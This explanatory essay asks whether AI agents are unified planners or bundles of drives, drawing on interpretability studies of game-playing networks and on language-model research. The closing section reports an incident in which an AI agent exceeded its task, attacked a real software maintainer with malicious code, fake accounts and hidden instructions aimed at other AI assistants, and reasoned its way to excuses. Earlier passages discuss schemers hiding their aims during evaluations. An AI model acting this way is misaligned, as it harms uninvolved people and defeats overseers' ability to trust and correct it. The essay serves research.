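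Defenders next reply that an agent with modest drives won't be very powerful, because power means steering distant parts of the world towards a chosen state. Sceptics answer that evolution has transformed the planet without aiming at any particular state. This example shows that large effects don't require a large goal, but because evolution is a process rather than an agent, it doesn't show that an agent with modest drives could run a ten-year project.

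### Unity through further training

Drives could merge through further training, the agent's own reflection or competition between agents. For training to merge them, conflicts between drives must reduce reward during training, and a shared goal must be easier to learn than a local fix. The robot that circles the docks loses battery, so training will probably stop it. But a habit of staying put for an hour after each move would prevent most of the loss without any new goal. And if a particular series of swaps never comes up in training, a drive that would lose from it gets as much reward as one that wouldn't.

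How hard it is to build in a shared goal depends on the agent's inner structure. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes a clean agent as having a slot for the goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve it. Training could change the goal in the slot, and the agent would immediately pursue the new one. In a messy agent, a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires produces the goal-directed behaviour, so its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills.

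Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to earn money for animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money, but enjoys doing every part of the job efficiently. They are equally fit and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better, because compassion slows Bob down and distracts him. Bob can't simply apply his abilities to a different aim. Similarly, replacing a messy AI's many drives with one goal may require changing what it notices and how it reacts, and it could perform worse during the transition.

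Carlsmith expects AIs at about human level, and even somewhat above it, to remain partly messy, because heuristics are often faster than explicit reasoning on familiar work. This wouldn't make them safe, since humans are messy too and still seek power.

Carlsmith also suggests that a schemer may need to be cleaner than an AI that is simply helpful. A schemer has to be ready to stop behaving well when the time comes, so its good behaviour can't consist entirely of fixed habits. An AI trained on short requests might get most of its reward through such habits, and then training would put little pressure on it to develop the cleaner structure.

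### Unity through the agent's own reflection

A second possibility is that the agent reorganizes its own values. In one form of this, which Richard Ngo calls value systematization, an agent comes to treat its narrow values as special cases of a broader one. For example, the cup robot might start with separate drives against bumping into people, scratching furniture and spilling coffee. On reflection, it might see all three as cases of not making people worse off. It would then close a window when rain was coming in, even though none of its old drives would have made it do so. It might also scratch a table to stop someone from falling.

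As *Two Tales of AI Takeover* explains, Ngo sees a trade-off between having simpler values and keeping the ones an agent already has. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many ordinary moral intuitions with one principle. An agent therefore becomes unified this way only if it cares enough about simplicity to give up some of its existing values. Even a reflective agent won't necessarily do so, since many people who find utilitarianism attractive still refuse to follow it when it conflicts too sharply with their intuitions.

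An agent that systematizes its values can still care about more than outcomes. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of an AI that values corrigibility, or accepting correction from people. If that value is hard to express as a preference about outcomes, the AI might treat it as basic and adjust its other values to fit.

Another argument is that a capable agent will protect its current goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Goals that first appeared in one context would then become permanent. The essay accepts that protecting a goal helps an agent achieve it, but points out that robbing a badly guarded bank is also a way to get money, and most people who want money don't rob banks because they have other values. The argument works only if protecting the goal is best by all the agent's values together. An agent whose other drives favour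 obeying its developers may well let them change the goal.

### Unity through competition

Competition could favour unified agents even if no individual agent merged its drives. If many AIs compete for money, computing power or customers, those that waste less will tend to spread. For unified agents to spread this way, AIs must differ in how unified they are, unity must help them win, and people must not stop the winners from spreading.

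Survival alone doesn't clearly favour a fixed goal. An agent can stay in operation by having drives for power, repairs and money that switch off when it has enough of each. A planner that also wants to make as many paperclips as possible has to divide its resources between surviving and making paperclips. It may plan better, but the extra goal isn't what helps it survive.

Some companies do seem to benefit from a drive that is never satisfied, since they keep trying to earn more however much they have already earned. They are probably the best existing example of competition favouring something like a maximizer, but even they contain many departments and people with their own aims.

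An agent also needs partners, and homeostatic agents may be easier to trust. A thirsty one might betray anyone who keeps it from water, but others can predict this. A planner with an unlimited goal might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner because it calculated that doing so would produce 0.01 per cent more paperclips. If potential partners can tell the two apart, the homeostatic agent should be able to make more deals.

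Observers may not be able to tell a planner from a homeostatic agent, because a planner can imitate one almost all the time and act differently only when a rare opportunity is worth it. Training might give the planner little practice at this, since rare opportunities produce few updates, but a good general planner could work out what to do when the opportunity came.

Predictability also makes an agent easier to exploit. A rival that knows when the cup robot goes to charge could feed it a false battery reading and take the cups while it is away. Planners have a similar weakness wherever their model of the world is wrong, but a planner that had considered false readings could check them against how long it had been driving. A homeostatic agent could also have a drive to check readings, but it might need another drive for each new trick. Unified planning should therefore help most where rivals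 keep inventing new tricks, and least where agents deal with the same partners for years and depend on their trust.

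## What has been found inside trained game-playing networks

Researchers can check some of these arguments by looking inside networks that gradient training has already produced. They have made the most progress with game-playing networks, because games have exact rules and these networks are small compared with today's language models.

### Looking for plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies have an open area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets.

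In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban very well. Each of its three layers stores a set of numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and keeps the stored numbers as a memory for the next one. It was given no model of the game or planning program. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a DRC using only rewards: +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

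A trained DRC behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels if it can process the opening position for a few extra steps before it moves. But a complicated set of learned rules might produce the same behavior. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore tested for planning inside the network, in three parts.

The researchers first looked for plans. They guessed that the network might represent, for each square, whether the agent will later push a box off it and in which direction. To test this, they recorded the network's activity during 3,000 games and trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict these pushes from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for each square. A second probe predicted the agent's own steps. Both were far more accurate than probes that received only the board, which suggests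 that the network had computed the future moves itself.

Bush and colleagues then examined how the plans form. When they drew the predicted pushes on the board as arrows, the arrows usually made connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes an obvious route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. When they held the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well. They describe their evidence about how plans form as mainly qualitative.

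Finally, the researchers altered the agent's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent then walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in only 28 to 34 per cent of the walking levels and 4 to 32 per cent of the box-pushing levels.

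Bush and colleagues also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Extra thinking time began to help reliably only once the probes could decode the plans well, as one would expect if the network uses the time to improve its plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a similar probe could predict more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found that early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Circling seems to give the agent time to plan. During these circles the plan grows by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at similar moments in other games. When the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

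The agent seems to walk in circles to gain time for planning. It loses 0.6 points for six steps, while a careless push can make it lose the 10 points for finishing the level. Keramati and colleagues described the same trade-off in animals.

### How the network builds and prunes a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains much of how a DRC makes its plans. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. A channel is a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers could read many channels without a probe. In a channel for pushing right, for instance, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

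Researchers classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which together hold the plan for the boxes and the agent. To test this, they cleared the memory in these channels at every step, so the channels could still respond to the current board but couldn't carry a plan from one step to the next. This cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, whereas clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

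The network extends its paths with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours, in the same way all over the board. Suppose a box stands at the left end of a corridor and its target is five squares to the right. In a simplified version of the process, the channel for pushing right would fill up like this:

| | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 (target) |
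|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → | |
| After one update | → | → | | → | → | |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | |

One kernel extends the path forwards from the box. If the agent pushes the box right from square 1, the box lands on square 2, and the agent may push it right again. Another kernel extends the path backwards from the target at square 5, which a box can reach from the left only if the agent pushes it right from square 4. The two halves meet after two updates, while a path growing only from the box would need four. These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so they amount to part of a model of the game.

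Other kernels let a path turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a path normally goes straight on until something stops it.

Walls produce negative values in the path channels. When a path runs into a wall, the kernels that extended it also carry the negative values back along it, which erases its last few squares. A weaker path can then take over at an earlier junction. In one large level, the path from the target went past the correct turning and ended at a wall. The network erased that stretch and tried the turning. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative value at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

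They made the same change in 512 other levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade. The change stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases when made in channels for the distant future, but in only 49 per cent when made in channels for roughly the next ten steps. Negative numbers in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

If a box could go two ways, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two of these channels, both routes stayed active. Robot arbitration uses the same winner-take-all rule, but this network uses it to choose between routes to the same goal. The mechanism appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels,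 extension kernels and winner-take-all connections.

### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search, because they couldn't find it assigning values to several plans and comparing them. The later study partly reverses this conclusion, since the network does compare paths, at least piece by piece, and the numbers in its path channels act somewhat like values.

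But these numbers don't match the reward. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so a longer path should have a lower value. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. So the network chooses the path it completes first. Normally that is also the shortest path, because paths grow one square at a time.

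Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is the kind of agent Hubinger and colleagues predicted, one that learned to pursue a goal by searching internally. The evidence for the search is good, but the objective is harder to locate because the preference for short paths comes from the speed at which paths grow and isn't part of any score. In Carlsmith's terms, the network is a rather messy planner, since nobody could change this preference by replacing a separately stored goal.

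The explanation also doesn't cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. In the 2024 study, editing the plan usually failed if the new push would obviously have trapped a box. The network may have a separate rule against such pushes, or the rest of the plan may have outweighed the one square the researchers edited.

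### A maze network with two aims

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), found a different organization. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, rewarding them +10 for reaching it. The cheese was always in the top-right corner square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, which had trained on 100,000 mazes with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

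When the cheese is somewhere else, this network sometimes goes to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time. They then fitted a formula with three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
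- the number of steps from the split to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese

The formula was right 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes not used to fit it, which removes more than a third of the errors. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased, so its choice between the two aims depends on the situation.

An agent that plans a route should base its choice on the number of steps to the cheese, but the third distance ignores walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese activates the pursuit of it, which would make cheese-seeking a context-dependent drive. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Without the third distance, the formula is still right 81.7 per cent of the time, and when the researchers fitted it to the other networks, this distance had no weight in three of them. The distance from the cheese to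 the corner matters much more, since accuracy drops to 75.9 per cent without it.

About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels with 256 numbers each. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the split changed. It changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

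The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single number out of the 32,768. When they set one position in one cheese channel to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. The average probability, per step, of following the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647, the agent would have only about a 1.3 per cent chance of walking ten steps without a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

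The agent's two aims, reaching the cheese and reaching the top right corner, seem to be at least partly separate inside the network. The researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. When they subtracted that change as the agent moved, it mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. They also recorded the change from opening a path to the far top right, and adding that change drew the agent more strongly to the corner. Applying both edits together produced both effects.

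Mini and colleagues looked for the network's aims and did not test whether it plans, so none of this shows how it finds its way. Even heading for a corner of a maze requires choosing the right corridor, so the network may work out routes for both aims, like the cup robot whose collecting and charging drives each plan a route. Or it might be using learned rules about the shapes of walls.

The network could be a unified planner that values both the cheese and the corner, but values the cheese less when it is farther away. Such a planner would also go for the cheese when it was close and for the corner when it wasn't. A clear effect of straight-line distance would count against this explanation, but that effect is the weakest of the three.

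### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. It was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, so it had to predict what a search would choose without running one.

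In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it finds the knight move, even though h4 is still empty. Jenner and colleagues tested this on 22,500 puzzles by replacing the activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly changed position. In the tenth layer, replacing it for the square of the third move (h4 in this puzzle) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the changed position, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50 to 37 per cent.

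The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. It is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, but setting it to zero substantially lowered the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

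Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles too hard for a weaker network, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of moves per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some information in the network about moves as far ahead as the seventh, although the signal was weak by then. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines, because disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose the other. But the parts of the network involved varied a lot with the type of position, so it doesn't seem to use a single method of looking ahead.

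A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they called forgotten puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final layer chose a different one. In 87 per cent of these, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

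The earlier tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on the forgotten puzzles as on solved ones, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the network's emphasis on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

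Leela's training method does not favour the safe moves in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and a general preference for safety works well in the ones that did. This preference resembles a habit in the model of Daw and colleagues, because it serves the same aim as the look-ahead but can defeat that aim in unusual situations.

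*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that another chess network uses deeper attention layers when it plays at a higher skill level. The paper compares this to the way strong human players plan further ahead than weak ones. The deeper layers could allow more look-ahead, but they could also apply better rules about the current position.

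### Rules of thumb in Othello

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from records of Othello games. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network receives only the moves so far, so it has to compute where the discs are.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a network trained on Othello represents the state of the board by its middle layers, and that deep versions of the network use this representation to make their predictions. A version with only one layer also contained information about the board but didn't use it. A probe can therefore find information that a network doesn't act on, which is why Bush and colleagues also edited the plans they found.

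*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked at how OthelloGPT gets from the board to its predictions. Many of its neurons follow short logical rules. One such rule might be that a move to a certain square is legal if that square is empty, the next square has an opponent's disc and the one after that has the player's own. Changing these neurons changed the predictions as expected. Other computation in the network is spread more widely and doesn't reduce to such rules.

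Othello-GPT has a model of the board but shows no sign of planning. Looking ahead would not have helped it, because whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, and the network was not rewarded for winning. The rules it learned are also not a bundle of drives, since they all contribute to one prediction.

### Why the networks differ

| Network | Aims found | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
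| Sokoban | One, getting boxes onto targets | Builds paths in advance and picks between them |
| Maze | Two, the cheese and the top-right corner | Unknown |
| Chess | One, matching the search's choice of move | Looks ahead in some positions, but a preference for safety can override the result |
| Othello | One, predicting legal moves | Many rules about the current board, plus less orderly computation |

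The Sokoban and maze results are compatible because the studies looked for different things. The Sokoban study looked for plans in a network that had little chance to acquire a second aim, while the maze study looked for aims in a network that may or may not plan. Still, the networks' training differed enough to suggest what affects whether an agent becomes a bundle of drives or a unified planner.

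Whether a network plans probably depends most on the task. Sokoban has irreversible moves, long solutions and a new layout in every level, which all favour planning over stored responses. In a maze, an agent can undo a wrong turn by walking back, so it has less need to plan. Many chess positions need no calculation, but a player has to look ahead to see the point of a sacrifice.

Architecture seems to matter less. The DRC suits planning because it has a memory, goes through its layers several times per move and treats neighbouring squares alike, but Leela looks ahead in a single pass. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, which has no memory. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a ResNet also had a plan that affected its moves, though most of their other findings held only for DRCs. We therefore can't assume that the maze network is unable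 to plan just because it has no memory.

Training data best explains how many aims a network has. The Sokoban network trained on 900,000 levels with boxes and targets in varied places, so going to a fixed location was not a good substitute for finding a target. In the maze, going to the top right always brought the agent close to the cheese, but it then had to find the cheese within a 5 by 5 area. Training could therefore reward both a pull towards the corner and a pull towards nearby cheese. This explanation fits Mini and colleagues' report that the two sister networks trained with cheese in the smallest areas did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. For the one with the smaller area, going to the corner was enough to earn the full reward.

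A direct test would be to train a DRC on Sokoban levels with every target in the top right, and then move the targets. If the training data determines how many aims the network learns, it should sometimes plan routes to the new targets and sometimes equally good routes to the old corner. But Sokoban might also lead the network to learn only one aim, because it gets no reward for a box one square away from its target, and a general tendency to push boxes towards the corner would leave most levels unsolved.

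## What language-model agents show

Each of the game-playing networks learned one game. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, and developers then train it with rewards on many kinds of task, so it has far more chances to acquire different methods and aims. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command or a file edit. Ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of what the model reads next.

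### Planning and shortcuts in a single pass

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes each token in one pass through its layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan without writing any reasoning, since it represented rhyme words internally before it began a line of verse. In 2025 Jatin Nainani and colleagues gave the same rhyming task to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found that it improvised instead of planning. When Gemma wrote short programs, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

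Arithmetic relies more on stored responses. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open models do arithmetic. They found that many neurons each followed a simple rule and raised the probability of answers that fitted it. They did not find a general procedure or a table of memorized answers. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those between 155 and 165. Only 158 fits all three. Like the rules in Othello-GPT, these are not a bundle of drives.

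### Written reasoning as a slower layer

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence. Developers work around this limit by training models to write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Later passes can use every token written so far, so the model can list several options, predict what each would lead to, and go back if one turns out badly.

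Suppose a coding agent sees an error message about a missing library. It might immediately install the library, because that is what usually follows such a message. If it reasons in writing first, it might work out that the newest version would break another part of the program, and install an older one instead.

A language-model agent that writes out its reasoning before acting resembles the hybrid robots in which a slow planner directed fast behaviours, but those robots had a separate program for planning. In a language model, the same network writes the reasoning and chooses the actions, and the reasoning is a long series of fast responses. The reasoning directs the agent only if the network later acts on it. An agent could write a sensible plan and then, forty commands later, react to an error message in a way that has nothing to do with the plan.

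### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Language models therefore mix planning with stored responses. It is harder to find out whether they have one aim. A planner with the wrong aim should go wrong in much the same way every time, whereas an agent with no stable aim might go wrong differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

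$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

For multiple-choice questions, let $f(c)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $c$ in one attempt, and let $c^*$ be the correct answer. Then

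$$E[-\log f(c^*)] = -\log \bar f(c^*) + E\big[D_{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\big]$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average over all attempts, which the researchers computed by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add to 1. $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

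The calculation is simpler for programming tasks, where automatic tests check the agent's code. If a share $p$ of attempts pass a test, the squared bias for that test is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and they add up to $1-p$, the share that fail. Two agents with the same average score can then differ completely in how consistent their errors are:

| | Passes test A | Passes test B | Average score | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
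|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about an AI's own attitudes, such as whether it minds being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question, each with a different random seed. They did the research in summer 2025, so the models are now well over a year old.

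The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer or took more actions to answer. Open-ended questions about attitudes have no correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied, and this also rose with length. Sonnet 4 gave a different reply to a question about disconnection in nearly every sample.

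Question difficulty might explain this pattern, since models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

As Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the transformers got bigger. The researchers take this to mean that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

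Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent, as expected. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging nine attempts divides the variance by nine but doesn't change the bias, so error-incoherence falls to 25 per cent. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

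### What inconsistent errors leave open

The consistency of an agent's errors doesn't show whether it has a single goal. A beginner at chess wants to win every game but loses each one in a different way. The cup robot with three drives has no overall aim, yet it backs away from the person in the corridor every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. A bundle of drives could also produce inconsistent errors if two drives were almost equally strong and tiny differences decided which one it acted on.

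RobertM's *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost completely incoherent errors but would hardly ever make any, so its high incoherence is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal. The formula for programming tasks has the same problem. With a single test, error-incoherence is $p(1-p)/(1-p)$, which simplifies to the pass rate, $p$. An agent that improves from passing half the time to passing 90 per cent of the time therefore goes from 50 to 90 per cent incoherent, whatever causes its remaining failures.

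RobertM also disputes the emphasis on size, pointing out that in another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size for four of the five groups of questions. A commenter on the post adds that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors would look highly incoherent.

Two of the paper's authors replied in the comments. One agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The other apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, arguing that companies work to reduce a model's total error, not to change how it splits into bias and variance, so it is still worth asking what the remaining errors will look like. This author added that a schemer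 would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted.

RobertM replied to another commenter that a schemer might look incoherent but friendly during the measurements. This seems right for tests like these. A schemer has no reason to get a science question wrong on purpose, or at least not in a way that reveals its aim, so its errors would be ordinary mistakes.

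The commenter's better argument for the measure was that a very capable model with the wrong aim should know which action serves that aim and take it every time. If it picked a new aim each day, it would keep undoing its own work. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against a powerful planner with the wrong aim, and stronger evidence when the task offers a chance to advance that aim.

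Even the result about length may have another cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to distinguish three causes of an agent's errors. The agent may lose track of information it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. If repeating the information just before the decision corrects the error, the agent had lost track of it. If giving the agent a way to ask for information corrects the error, it had failed to look. Only errors that survive both changes suggest that something is wrong with what the agent values. The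 author expects lost information to explain most of the inconsistency in long tasks.

The study also compared separate runs, not moments within a single run. An agent might settle on a wrong aim in one run out of five and pursue it steadily until that run ended. Its errors would look inconsistent across runs, even though it behaved like a planner within the bad run.

### Preferences that fit one scale

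Another way to look for a single standard is to ask models what they prefer. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The coherence theorems are about this sort of consistency.

Others doubt that such answers reflect stable preferences. Also in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to surveys about values changed with the format of the questions. Forcing a choice can also hide a gap in an agent's preferences, because researchers may record whichever option it picks as its preference.

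A model's preferences between short descriptions could become more consistent with scale even if its errors on hard tasks did not, because choosing between two descriptions is very different from repairing a program. A bundle of drives could give consistent answers to a questionnaire if one drive governed its answers and others governed its actions during tasks. So researchers also have to compare a model's answers with its actions.

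### An attack the model called harmful

Two cases from late 2026 can be used to compare what agents do in different situations. The researchers were not trying to settle whether agents are bundles of drives or unified planners, but both accounts make predictions about the results.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a hacking challenge that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

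In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the run caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 avoided unsanctioned action in 34 of 43 runs, so its error-incoherence was 79 per cent if unsanctioned action is the only error counted. Yet the attack was sustained and well organized, so inconsistency across runs doesn't rule out planning within a run.

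In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied how Mythos 5 had come to attack a real person. During long tasks, agents replace their earlier records with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

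With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

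These attacks could come from a unified planner whose only goal was to complete the challenge. Such a planner could state that an attack was harmful and still attack. It might stop when told not to attack if it interpreted the instruction to mean that an attack would no longer count as a solution. A unified planner that gave much weight to harm doesn't fit, because its attacks should have become rarer as the evidence of harm grew. Lost information doesn't explain the attacks well either, because the researchers had put the relevant facts into the summary just before the model acted.

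A bundle of drives would also produce the gap. A direct question about harm could trigger what the model had learned about judging harm, while a long hacking task could trigger drives for getting past obstacles. An explicit order not to attack could then trigger a drive to follow instructions.

The model's excuses fit a bundle of drives slightly better than a unified planner. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the person must be part of the test because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human developers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A planner that gave harm no weight would not need this conclusion, but in a bundle, believing it could switch off a drive against harming people.

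However, training could have produced the excuses without any such drive. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" but could not check this explanation because they had no access to the training process. The models also reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

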